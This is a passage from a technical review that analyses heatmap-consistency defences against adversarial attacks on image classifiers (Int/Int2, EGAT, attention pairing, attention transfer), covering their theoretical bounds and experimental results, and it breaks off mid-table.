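The clean margin is 3, so a successful attack needs a distance $D$ of at least 1.5. This attack doesn't change the true-class heatmap but moves the wrong-class heatmap by 3.5, so $D$ is 1.75. With a loss that compares only true-class heatmaps, the distance would be 0 even though the prediction has changed. If the attack had stopped at a tie, with a wrong-class heatmap of (3, 1, 0), $D$ would have been exactly 1.5.

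The result still holds when a classifier adds a constant to each class score, as many do. The heatmap then sums to the score minus that constant, which cancels because the proof uses only changes in scores. Boopathy and colleagues also extend the result to heatmaps whose sum is an increasing function $g$ of the score, with the same $g$ for every class. The bound is then half the difference between $g(s_y(x))$ and $g(s_{y'}(x))$.

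In practice the bound is fairly tight. For a small network on CIFAR-10, Boopathy and colleagues found a median distance of 4.36 against a median bound of 3.54. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the medians were 9.82 and 8.11. These medians come from separate distributions, so they don't show the size of the gap for any one image.

They also ran attacks designed to change the prediction while disturbing the CAM heatmaps as little as possible. On CIFAR-10, a 60% larger budget changed the smallest heatmap distance they could achieve by about 9% for the true class alone and about 3% for both classes. That fits a lower limit on the distance that doesn't depend on the budget.

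### From the bound to a training loss

Proposition 1 applies to one fixed network. A defence that relied on it would have to produce networks whose heatmaps move by less than half the margin on new images, under every perturbation within the budget. However, training covers only the training images and the perturbations that PGD finds for them.

The defender also doesn't know which wrong class the attacker will target. Boopathy and colleagues' training methods, Int and Int2, therefore replace the wrong-class distance with an average over all wrong classes, each weighted by its probability on the attacked image. The bound doesn't hold for this substitute distance. If the example above has only two classes, scores of 4 and 4.5 give the wrong class a probability of about 0.62. The substitute distance is then ½ × 0.62 × 3.5, or about 1.09, which is below the limit of 1.5 even though the attack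 succeeded.

A network can also reduce the distance without becoming harder to attack. If training divides the weights of the last layer by ten, all CAM heatmaps, distances and margins shrink tenfold. The heatmap term drops by 90%, but the same attacks still succeed. The classification loss counteracts this shrinkage because smaller margins mean less confident predictions, so the outcome depends on the heatmap term's weight in the total loss. Robustness depends on the distance relative to the margin, which a loss that penalises only the distance doesn't measure.

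The proof also does not show why heatmaps are needed. It uses each heatmap only through its sum, which is the class score. A loss that directly penalised changes in the two scores would support the same conclusion, and it would allow harmless changes that a heatmap loss penalises. For example, if an attack turns the true-class heatmap (3, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 3) and leaves the other heatmap unchanged, $D$ is 3, twice the bound, but both scores and the prediction stay the same. Keeping evidence in the same locations might still help a network learn better features, but Proposition 1 gives no reason to expect this.

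### Where standard Grad-CAM departs from completeness

In networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, such as ResNets, Grad-CAM before the ReLU is CAM with a constant scale factor, so it is still complete. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the scale factor doesn't affect the displayed heatmap, because software normalises it anyway. But normalisation also removes the link to the score that Proposition 1 relies on.

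The ReLU breaks the link too, because it hides evidence against a class, as in the earlier "dog" example. Start again from the clean heatmaps (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and suppose an attack adds evidence against the true class in the third cell:

| | True-class heatmap | Wrong-class heatmap | Distance $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Attacked, before the ReLU | (3, 1, −3.5) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.75 |
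| Attacked, after the ReLU | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

The true class's score falls from 4 to 0.5, below the wrong class's score of 1, so the attack succeeds. The rectified heatmaps of both classes don't change, so even a loss that compares both would not detect the attack. The extension to increasing functions of the score doesn't help, because such a function would have to fall when the score does, but the rectified true-class heatmap sums to 4 both before and after the attack.

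Min-max scaling discards a heatmap's strength, so (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0) both become (1, 0.33, 0), although their scores are 4 and 8. An attack can therefore raise a wrong class's score without changing its scaled heatmap. For example, if the wrong-class heatmap goes from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 5, 0), its score rises from 1 to 5 and exceeds the true class's score of 4. Both heatmaps scale to (0, 1, 0), so the scaled distance is 0, while the unscaled $D$ is 2.

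Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, found further problems with scaled CAM heatmaps. Adding the same constant to every class score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but changes a heatmap scaled by its maximum after negative values are removed. Min-max scaling corrects this fault but always gives the lowest cell a value of zero, even if the network's output depends on that cell. Their alternative, CALM, builds the heatmap into the classifier so that the heatmap's values add up to the class probability. The proof of Proposition 1 would work for such heatmaps, with probabilities in place of scores. However, changing the classifier this way reduces its accuracy.

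In networks that don't end in pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM can lose completeness even before the ReLU because it averages the gradient over each feature map. Draelos and Carin (2020) showed this in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* for networks whose final layer has a separate weight for each position. For example, a single feature map of two cells with values (3, 1) and weights (1, −1) gives a score of 3 − 1 = 2. The average gradient is 0, so the Grad-CAM heatmap is blank. If an attack swaps the two values, the score falls to −2 and the heatmap stays blank.

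Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of an average gradient. In this example it gives (3, −1) before the attack and (1, −3) after it, whose sums are the correct scores, 2 and −2. Their guarantee covers networks that end in one fully connected layer, so it does not cover VGG-16, which has three. *Respond-CAM* (2018), which adapts Grad-CAM to three-dimensional images, calls completeness the "sum-to-score property" and finds that Grad-CAM hardly meets it outside a special case.

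A Grad-CAM loss can still satisfy the premise of Proposition 1 if the network ends in pooling and one linear layer. The loss has to use the last feature maps, omit the ReLU, compare both classes, and either leave the heatmaps unscaled or divide them all by the same number. Dividing them shrinks the margin in the bound by the same factor.

The choice of distance also matters, because many losses use the mean squared difference, which is small when a change is spread over many cells. Suppose the margin is 3 and the heatmaps have 16 cells, as in the usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. An attack can produce a tie by lowering each cell of the true-class heatmap by 0.094 and raising each cell of the wrong-class heatmap by the same amount. The mean squared difference is then only about 0.009, so a loss that looks negligible may still allow the prediction to change.

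A weaker result holds for losses that keep the ReLU. The L1 distance between two full heatmaps equals the distance between their positive parts plus the distance between their negative parts. A standard unscaled Grad-CAM loss controls only the positive parts. If it keeps the distance between them small for both classes, a successful attack has to work mostly by adding evidence against the true class or removing evidence against the wrong one. How easily attackers can do that has to be tested experimentally. If the loss also applies min-max scaling, even this result fails, as the wrong-class heatmap (0, 5, 0) shows.

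### Alignment between the image and the input gradient

Another theoretical result concerns the input gradient instead of Grad-CAM. Adversarially trained networks tend to have input gradients in which the object is recognisable, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) explains this by how closely the gradient points in the same direction as the image, with both treated as vectors of pixel values. The paper defines a prediction's robustness as the Euclidean length of the shortest perturbation that changes it, which is not the same as a limit on the change to each pixel.

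In the simplest case, two classes share one linear score, $\langle x,z\rangle$, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the score determines the class, and the input gradient is the weight vector $z$. The nearest point where the prediction changes lies at a distance of

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\varphi|,$$

where φ is the angle between image and gradient. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression the alignment, so in this case robustness and alignment are the same number. For an image with two pixels, (3, 4), the length is 5. With weights (1, 0), both robustness and alignment are 3. With weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the image, both reach their maximum of 5.

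Adding a constant $b$ to the score changes the distance to $|\langle x,z\rangle+b|/\|z\|$ but leaves the formula for alignment the same, so the two can differ. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and $b$ = −4.9, the alignment is still 5, but the score and the distance to a changed prediction are both only 0.1. A small change to the image can therefore change the prediction, even though the gradient points in exactly the same direction as the image.

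A classifier can also be robust but have low alignment. Image pipelines routinely centre pixel values, and subtracting 3.5 from both pixels turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5). The original classifier, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and no constant, now needs a constant of 4.9 to give the same predictions. Its robustness is still 5, but its alignment is only 0.1. Etmann and colleagues note that alignment depends on how the image is represented, so a loss that rewarded it would depend on an arbitrary choice of pixel scale.

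For a network with many classes, let $m(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of its nearest competitor, and let $g$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the pixels. If the network were linear around the image, the distance to the competitor would be

$$\tilde\rho(x)=\frac{m(x)}{\|g\|}.$$

The next step uses a property of networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. Without constants in the layers, doubling the image doubles every score, and each score then equals the image multiplied by its own gradient, $\langle x,\nabla s_c(x)\rangle$. Constants add a remainder β, so $m(x)=\langle x,g\rangle+\beta$. Dividing by the length of $g$ and bounding the two parts separately gives the general statement:

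$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\frac{|\langle x,g\rangle|}{\|g\|}+\frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}.$$

The first part is again an alignment, here between the image and the gradient of the difference between two scores. A heatmap normally explains only one class, but replacing $g$ with the gradient of the predicted class's score adds another error term, which grows with the length of the image and with the difference in direction between the two gradients.

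This is an upper bound on robustness. When the remainder is small, high estimated robustness requires high alignment. Higher alignment raises the bound but doesn't by itself guarantee more robustness. Since the proof starts from an equality, it also gives a lower bound, the alignment minus $|\beta|/\|g\|$. With a constant of −4.9, the lower bound is 5 − 4.9 = 0.1, which is the true distance. The lower bound is useful only when the remainder is small compared with the alignment, and the theorem doesn't ensure that training for alignment keeps it small.

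Both bounds also concern an estimate of robustness based on the gradient at one point. The estimate is exact only if the network stays linear all the way to the decision boundary, which Etmann and colleagues say is typically not the case. In their tests, it correlated highly with distances found by a strong attack. Alignment correlated closely with estimated robustness across individual MNIST digits, but they saw no correlation across individual ImageNet photographs.

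Etmann and colleagues suggest a possible training penalty for the score $s$ of a class:

$$\lambda\big(\|x\|^2\|\nabla s(x)\|^2-\langle x,\nabla s(x)\rangle^2\big).$$

The penalty is zero when the gradient points along the image, but also when the gradient is zero. For the image (3, 4) and a gradient of (1, 0), the product of their squared lengths minus their squared dot product is 25 − 9 = 16. Halving the gradient reduces this to 4 without changing the angle. A network trained this way might therefore become more robust because its gradients are smaller, which older input-gradient penalties already achieve. Etmann and colleagues point out this confound themselves.

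The theorem doesn't transfer directly to Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are coarse, have no negative values and come from a late layer. Explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT), the method by Chen and colleagues, uses a grey version of the photograph as its target heatmap. The bounds above therefore don't establish how robust a network trained with EGAT will be, although matching a heatmap to a grey photograph looks similar to aligning a gradient with the image.

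### The generalisation bound for EGAT

Chen and colleagues offer their own theory for EGAT, in the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Results of this kind bound how much worse a network may do on new data than on its training data, with a stated probability. Their theorem applies to a simplified loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbf 1[\text{wrong class}]+\mu\,\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{G}\Big).$$

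The first term is 1 if the network misclassifies the attacked image and 0 otherwise. The second measures how much the heatmap Φ changes, where μ is a weight and $G$ is a limit on the heatmap's size. The grey target image in the actual training loss doesn't appear here.

Write $R$ for the expected loss on new images and $\hat R$ for the average loss on $n$ training images with $d$ pixel values each. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-q$,

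$$R\le\hat R+O\Big(\frac{(\kappa_f+\kappa_\Phi)\sqrt d+\log(1/q)}{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

Here $\kappa_f$ and $\kappa_\Phi$ are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the network's output and its heatmap can change as the image changes. The theorem assumes that both exist.

Even taken as stated, the theorem doesn't show that EGAT is better than standard adversarial training. Setting μ to zero gives the standard adversarial loss and removes $\kappa_\Phi$ from the bound in the proof. For the same network, the bound on the gap between training and new data is therefore larger with the heatmap term than without it. EGAT can do better only if training with the heatmap term lowers the attacked error on the training images or makes $\kappa_f$ smaller, and the theorem covers neither.

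The bound is also probably too loose to be informative. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for the ResNet-50 used in the experiments, has about 150,000 values. The larger of the two benchmarks has about 15,000 training images in total. The ratio $\sqrt d/\sqrt n$ is then about 3.2, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound can be informative only if the Lipschitz constants and the constant hidden in the $O$ are small, and Chen and colleagues report no measurements of either.

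The proof sketch also wrongly treats the classification error as a Lipschitz function of the image. This error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, however smooth the scores are. Researchers usually avoid the jump by replacing the error with a loss that rises gradually as the margin shrinks. The stated rate doesn't follow from Lipschitz constants alone either. Over all Lipschitz functions of $d$ variables, the worst-case generalization gap shrinks only at a rate of about $n^{-1/d}$, which is extremely slow for images. A faster rate would need further assumptions about the network.

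A separate lemma deals with changes of background. It splits each image into object values and background values, and compares two images with the same object on different backgrounds. Let Δ be the change in the background. The lemma states that

$$\|f(x_{\text{test}})-f(x_{\text{train}})\|\le\|\nabla_{\text{bg}}f(x_{\text{train}})\|\,\|\Delta\|+\frac{\kappa_\Phi}{2}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\nabla_{\text{bg}}f$ is the gradient with respect to the background. This is a standard bound from calculus if the gradient of $f$ itself has Lipschitz constant $\kappa_\Phi$. In the lemma, however, $\kappa_\Phi$ belongs to the heatmap. Chen and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the heatmap has the same norm as the input gradient. Equal norms would not be enough, since two vectors of equal length can point in different directions, and Grad-CAM doesn't have the same norm as the input gradient in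 general.

A tiny network shows that the lemma can fail for Grad-CAM. Let the network's score be $\max(b-1,0)$, where $b$ is one background pixel, and let its only feature-map cell have the same value. The Grad-CAM heatmap then equals the score, and both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. At $b$ = 0.9 the gradient is zero. Moving to $b$ = 1.5 changes the score by 0.5, but the lemma's upper bound is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. The gradient jumps at $b$ = 1, and ResNet-50 has a very large number of ReLUs that produce such jumps.

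Whether Grad-CAM has a useful Lipschitz constant depends on how a method computes the heatmap. For a ResNet's last layer, an unscaled heatmap of the class score is a fixed weighted sum of feature maps, so a constant exists, though it may be large. Min-max scaling can greatly amplify tiny changes in a nearly flat heatmap. According to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), the variant Grad-CAM++ uses ratios of derivatives, so its heatmap can also jump after a small change in the input.

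Chen and colleagues also assume that the correct label depends only on the object. The inequality doesn't need this assumption, because it compares outputs and doesn't involve labels. The assumption justifies the goal of training a network to ignore the background, since the background would then carry no information about the label. In real photographs, the background often does carry such information. The object also occupies different pixels in different images, so no fixed split of the pixels separates it from the background.

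The lemma also doesn't cover the attacks used to measure robust accuracy. It requires the object to stay the same, but Chen and colleagues apply it to a clean image and its adversarial counterpart, and PGD changes pixels on the object as well as behind it.

Chen and colleagues' claim that EGAT is more stable than standard adversarial training depends on one further step, which they assert without deriving. They argue that penalising heatmap changes makes the network rely less on the background and lowers $\kappa_\Phi$, and conclude that the trained network has "provably smaller output deviation". But a Lipschitz constant is a bound over all possible images, while training reduces heatmap changes only at the attacked training images. The grey target may even encourage reliance on the background, since a bright sky behind a dark animal has a high target value. Their theory therefore does not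 explain the high accuracy under attack that they report for EGAT, which is an experimental finding.

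## Experiments that match the heatmaps of clean and attacked images

The defences in this group use the network's own heatmap of the clean image as the target and penalise any change to it under attack. The loss would preserve a heatmap even if it highlighted the wrong region, so these experiments can show whether stable heatmaps accompany robust predictions, but not whether the network relies on the right evidence.

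The main experiments date from 2019 and 2020, before AutoAttack became a standard test. Testing whether the heatmap term itself adds robustness requires comparing two networks that differ only in that term, but the best-known comparisons often change the classification loss as well.

### Int and Int2

Boopathy and colleagues based Int and Int2 on Proposition 1. Both methods penalise heatmap changes for the true class and, weighted by probability, for all the wrong classes:

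$$\tilde D(x,x')=\tfrac12\|H_y(x)-H_y(x')\|_1+\tfrac12\sum_{c\ne y}p_c(x')\,\|H_c(x)-H_c(x')\|_1.$$

Here $p_c(x')$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$ on the attacked image. When an attack succeeds, the newly predicted class has the highest probability, so its heatmap gets the most weight in the sum. The heatmaps are CAM heatmaps that keep their negative values, which avoids the problems the ReLU causes in Grad-CAM.

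The total loss is the classification loss plus $\gamma\tilde D$, with γ set to 0.01. Int and Int2 differ in how they choose the attacked image $x'$. In Int, PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the heatmaps most. In Int2, PGD raises the classification loss, as in ordinary adversarial training, and the heatmap term penalises whatever heatmap change results. Both methods train with the classification loss on the clean image only. This loss doesn't directly penalise misclassifying an attacked image, so any robustness has to come from the heatmap term. Two variants, Int-Adv and Int2-Adv, use the classification loss on attacked images instead.

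Boopathy and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into a few broad classes. They tested with 200 steps of PGD because accuracy could keep falling up to that point. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a narrow residual network, trained with a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
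| Ordinary training | 76.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% |
| TRADES | 76.5% | 46.0% | 17.0% |
| Int, true class only | 68.5% | 36.0% | 6.5% |
| Int | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% |
| Int2 | 69.0% | 46.5% | 29.0% |
| Int-Adv | 66.5% | 51.0% | 32.0% |
| Int2-Adv | 68.0% | 48.5% | 33.5% |

Int raises accuracy at the full attack budget from 6% to 27% without training the network to classify attacked images. The version that compares only true-class heatmaps gains almost nothing at that budget. This agrees with the theory, since an attack can raise a wrong class's score without changing the true-class heatmap.

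It is less clear that the location of the evidence matters, because the experiments lack a control that penalises only changes in the scores. TRADES comes closest, but Boopathy and colleagues ran it with β = 1, and 6 is a common choice on CIFAR-10.

### What 200 test images can show

Each accuracy in the table comes from 200 random test images. If a network's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ images is

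$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 3.1 points for Int's 27% and 2.7 points for adversarial training's 17%. The 10-point gap is a difference of 20 images out of 200, 54 against 34. If the two samples were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 4.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 18 points. Int is therefore probably more robust than this baseline, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Testing both networks on the same images would usually narrow the interval, because images that are hard for one network tend to be hard for the other. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.6 points.

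Int's advantage in clean accuracy, 73.5% against 72.0%, is a difference of three images, which is not evidence of a gain. The 4.5-point difference in clean accuracy between Int and Int2 is also within sampling error. Int2-Adv beats adversarial training by 16.5 points at 8/255, almost four times the standard error of that difference. These calculations account only for the choice of test images. Results also vary between training runs of the same method, but the table has no repeated runs to estimate that variation.

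### The weak adversarial-training baseline

Adversarial training usually reaches far more than 17% on CIFAR-10. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2022), Li, Goodman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the same budget and reached 83.2% clean accuracy, 51.6% under seven-step PGD and 46.1% under AutoAttack. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), plain training with PGD-10 gives a PreActResNet-18 an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.95% ± 0.54. The best network in the table above reaches 33.5% under PGD, well below the robust accuracies in both papers.

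Part of the difference comes from the network. Boopathy and colleagues used a residual network with 16 to 64 filters per layer, compared with 64 to 512 in a ResNet-18. Their network classifies only 76.5% of clean images correctly even with ordinary training. The training schedule probably matters too. To keep clean accuracy high, Boopathy and colleagues began with 5,000 steps on clean images and then raised the budget steadily until the end of training. The network was therefore trained on attacks of the full 8/255 only at the end. At 4/255, a budget reached much earlier in training, adversarial training ties with Int at 48.5%.

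The ordinary network's results also give reason to doubt the attack. An undefended network should have almost no accuracy at 8/255, and the undefended ResNet-18 in Li and colleagues' tests had less than 1%. The narrow network stays at exactly 6% for every budget from 6/255 to 10/255. This suggests that the attack missed some harmful perturbations, and it may have missed some on the defended networks too. Boopathy and colleagues did check for gradient masking, and found that accuracy fell with a larger budget and with more attack steps. Int's accuracy at 8/255 fell from 62% after one step to 31% after ten and 27.5% after a hundred. But a defence can pass both checks and still do worse against a different kind of attack.

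The Restricted ImageNet comparison has a more serious problem, because the training budget was 0.003, which is less than 1/255, while the smallest test budget was 2/255. Adversarial training with so small a budget changes a network little, and its clean accuracy of 79.0% was slightly above the 77.0% of ordinary training. Int had a lower clean accuracy, 66.0%, but its accuracy at 8/255 was 28.0%, against 7.0% for adversarial training. Sampling error can't easily explain either difference. However, a larger training budget would normally have made adversarial training more robust and lowered its clean accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show whether Int offers a better trade-off or a different point on the same trade-off.

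### Adding the heatmap term to adversarial training

Int2-Adv and adversarial training use the same kind of attack and both compute the classification loss on attacked images, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the heatmap term. Boopathy and colleagues report results for both methods on four combinations of dataset and network. The "Small" network has three convolutional layers and "Pool" has two. Robust accuracy is measured under 200-step PGD with the same perturbation budget as in training, which is 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

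| Dataset and network | Clean, without the term | Clean, with it | Robust, without the term | Robust, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Small | 98.0% | 95.5% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| MNIST, Pool | 93.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Small | 50.5% | 39.5% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 72.0% | 68.0% | 17.0% | 33.5% |

The heatmap term raises robust accuracy by about 17 points in two cases and makes no clear difference in the other two. It lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 to 11 points. Only some of these drops would be distinguishable from sampling error individually, but clean accuracy is lower in all four cases. The large gains in robust accuracy occur with Pool, where adversarial training does much worse than with Small on the same digits, and with the residual network, which has the weakest baseline. The term may therefore partly compensate for adversarial training that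 worked poorly.

The results for the Small network on CIFAR-10 also weaken the case for comparing two classes. Several rows are labeled differently in the tables for 10 and 200 attack steps, so it is unclear which figures belong to Int and which to its true-class version. Under the 200-step table's labels, Int has 21.5% robust accuracy and the true-class version has 26.5%. The 10-step table's labels fit the other results better, and under them Int has about 23% and the true-class version about 21.5%. Int has no clear lead under either labeling, and both versions are below adversarial training, which has 28.5%.

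Int and Int2 are more accurate than adversarial training when an attack exceeds the training budget. On MNIST with the Small network, adversarial training's accuracy falls from 89% at a budget of 0.3 to zero at 0.4, while Int keeps 14%, Int2 38.5% and Int2-Adv 62%. This advantage doesn't extend to every unfamiliar attack. On the Small CIFAR-10 network, Int did better than adversarial training against only one of the five attacks tested, which were artificial snow, a striped noise pattern and three attacks based on image compression.

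The weight γ also affects the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 test with a training budget of 6/255, doubling γ from 0.005 to 0.01 raised Int's robust accuracy by 13 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 5.5 points. On MNIST, raising γ above 0.01 reduced clean accuracy further and slightly reduced robust accuracy.

### Attention pairing and logit pairing

Goodman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing*, combined a map-matching term with a separate penalty on score changes, which makes it possible to compare the two. Logit pairing penalises the squared difference between the class scores, or logits, of a clean image and its attacked version. Attention pairing does the same for maps:

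$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{logits}}+\beta\sum_j\left\|\frac{Q_j(x')}{\|Q_j(x')\|_2}-\frac{Q_j(x)}{\|Q_j(x)\|_2}\right\|_2.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of adversarial training, α and β are weights, and $Q_j$ is the map at layer $j$, written as a vector. The maps are the kind that Zagoruyko and Komodakis used, which aren't specific to a class. Proposition 1 doesn't apply to such maps, so any benefit must have another explanation, such as more stable features in the earlier layers.

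The 2019 tests used 17 kinds of flower, four ImageNet classes, and photographs of dogs and cats. At a budget of 0.25, the accuracies were as follows:

| Training method | Flowers | Four ImageNet classes | Dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 55% | 76% | 51% |
| Logit pairing | 47% | 54% | 57% |
| Attention pairing | 41% | 76% | 50% |
| Both | 68% | 82% | 67% |

Adding attention pairing to logit pairing raises accuracy by 10 to 28 points, but neither kind of pairing alone improves on adversarial training for flowers or the ImageNet classes. Goodman and colleagues don't explain why the two work so much better together. The terms may really interact, or the single-term versions may have had poorly chosen weights.

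Other features of the test make the figures hard to interpret. The ImageNet test set has only 50 images per class, or 200 in total, so the 6-point lead over adversarial training is about 1.5 standard errors. On dogs and cats, adversarial training and attention pairing both score 50%, the same as guessing. The article gives no clean accuracies, so these tests don't show whether matching heatmaps lowers clean accuracy.

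The attacks were also weak for their budgets. Goodman and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the defended network's weights and so must prepare the attack on another network, from which it may not transfer. A second set of flower results used a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. An optimal attack could therefore reduce any classifier to guessing, with about 6% accuracy, but the combined method still scored 50%. Its accuracy on the ImageNet classes didn't change when the budget was doubled.

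The same group's journal version, by Li and colleagues, added a much better test in 2022. The attacker knows everything about the network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and has a perturbation budget of 8/255. The figures are averages of three runs. RayS is an attack that uses only the predicted class and no gradients.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, seven steps | AutoAttack | RayS | Training time |
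|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.2% | 51.6% | 46.1% | 57.3% | 2.6 hours |
| Logit pairing | 82.7% | 52.7% | 46.8% | 59.4% | 2.6 hours |
| Attention pairing | 83.5% | 53.0% | 48.4% | 59.2% | 2.6 hours |
| TRADES | 82.1% | 54.6% | 49.0% | 58.9% | 3.7 hours |

This is the best evidence from the early work that matching heatmaps improves on competent adversarial training alone. Attention pairing raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points, while runs in similar experiments vary by about half a point. It also beats logit pairing by 1.6 points, which suggests that matching heatmaps helps in a way that matching logits doesn't. Under the RayS attack, it has no such advantage over logit pairing. Clean accuracy is 0.3 points higher than without the attention-pairing term, which is too small a difference to count as a gain, but there is no sign of a loss.

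The improvement is still modest. Averaging the network's parameters during training added about three points in the comparison by Wang and colleagues described earlier. TRADES is slightly more robust than attention pairing here, but its clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower and it takes 42% longer to train. The table omits the article's proposed method, which combines both kinds of pairing, so the test doesn't show whether the large gains from 2019 hold against an attacker who knows the weights. That matters because stronger attacks later undid much of the robustness first reported for logit pairing.

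### Matching input gradients

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) uses almost the same loss, but to protect the explanation from an attacker who leaves the prediction correct. The loss is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image plus the squared difference between the input-gradient maps of the clean and attacked images. The attack tries to displace the most important pixels and backtracks whenever a step would change the predicted class.

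Levine and colleagues replaced the network's ReLUs with SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU. In a ReLU network, the input gradient is constant within small regions and jumps between them, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack on the gradient. On MNIST, they measured what share of the most important quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter after the attack. Two random selections would share 25%. The overlap was 57.3% with ordinary training and over 80% with the consistency term. Even a very large weight on the term reduced clean accuracy only slightly.

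Keeping the explanation stable therefore had little effect on accuracy, but MNIST is an easy dataset on which most methods lose little accuracy. Levine and colleagues didn't test whether the network's predictions had also become more robust. They did test whether adversarial training for classification stabilizes the explanation, and found that it raised the overlap only to 58.5%.

That result may not hold for other datasets. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) finds that adversarial training stabilises gradient-based explanations more effectively on CIFAR-10 than on larger datasets. It also finds that input gradients change more under attack than Grad-CAM heatmaps, with average sensitivities of 0.27 and 0.09 respectively for a ResNet34 without added regularisation. If Grad-CAM heatmaps are already fairly stable, a consistency term has less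 instability to remove.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods tend to use consistency between clean and attacked maps as one part of a larger design. Chen and colleagues' EGAT, for example, combines it with the grey target image. Researchers have also applied the idea to models that link images with text, using maps that combine feature activations with gradients of the decision. When a method changes several components at once, its overall accuracy doesn't show what the consistency term contributed.

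*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains vision transformers to keep their explanations consistent when an image undergoes a geometric transformation, such as a rotation. One ablation removes the constraint on the order in which the explanation method selects image regions. Clean accuracy is 82.20% with the constraint and 82.18% without it, while accuracy on corrupted images is higher with the constraint in every group tested. The ablation covers only this part of the loss, and image corruptions are much easier to withstand than perturbations chosen by an attacker.

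According to Wang and colleagues, consistency terms can make adversarially trained networks more robust, but usually lower their clean accuracy further. These terms penalise differences between a network's predictions on several versions of an image, or between its current predictions and an average of its earlier ones. Attention pairing did not measurably lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the heatmap term in Int2-Adv lowered it on all four networks. The two methods use different maps, networks and training schedules, so we can't tell from the existing results which of these explains the difference.

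## Experiments that take the target heatmap from a teacher network

When a network supplies its own target heatmaps, adversarial training can degrade them along with the network's clean accuracy. Several defences avoid this by taking the heatmaps from a teacher, a second network whose weights stay fixed. The teacher usually learns from clean images only and classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's heatmaps for clean images while training on attacked versions of the same images. The aim is for adversarial training to make the student robust while the more accurate teacher's heatmaps help it keep some of its clean accuracy.

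A heatmap shows which parts of an image the teacher relies on, but not which features it uses there. A teacher trained on clean images may highlight a dog's head because of fine textures that an attack can easily change. A student with the same heatmap could rely on those textures or on the shape of the ears, and only the classification loss on attacked images favors the ears.

### Attention transfer

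Li, Feng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness via Attention Transfer*, applied this design to standard Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their method, ATAT, starts the student from the teacher's weights and compares heatmaps for the true class at the last convolutional layer. Write $H_T$ and $H_S$ for the teacher's and student's heatmaps, $s_S$ for the student's class scores, $x$ for the clean image and $x'$ for the attacked one. The loss is

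$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1\Big(\|H_T(x)-H_S(x')\|_2+\|H_T(x)-H_S(x)\|_2\Big)+\lambda_2\|s_S(x)-s_S(x')\|_2.$$

The cross-entropy term applies to both clean and attacked images. The first heatmap distance keeps the student's heatmap from changing under attack, and the second keeps its clean heatmap close to the teacher's. The last term, logit pairing, also covers the wrong classes that the heatmap terms leave out.

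Li and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with seven-step PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. TLA, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, pulls an attacked image's features towards those of its clean version and away from those of other classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.01% | 0.00% | 78.68% | 0.00% |
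| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.25% | 45.87% | 61.14% | 24.09% |
| Logit pairing | 86.52% | 46.28% | 66.04% | 26.60% |
| TLA | 86.21% | 51.59% | – | – |
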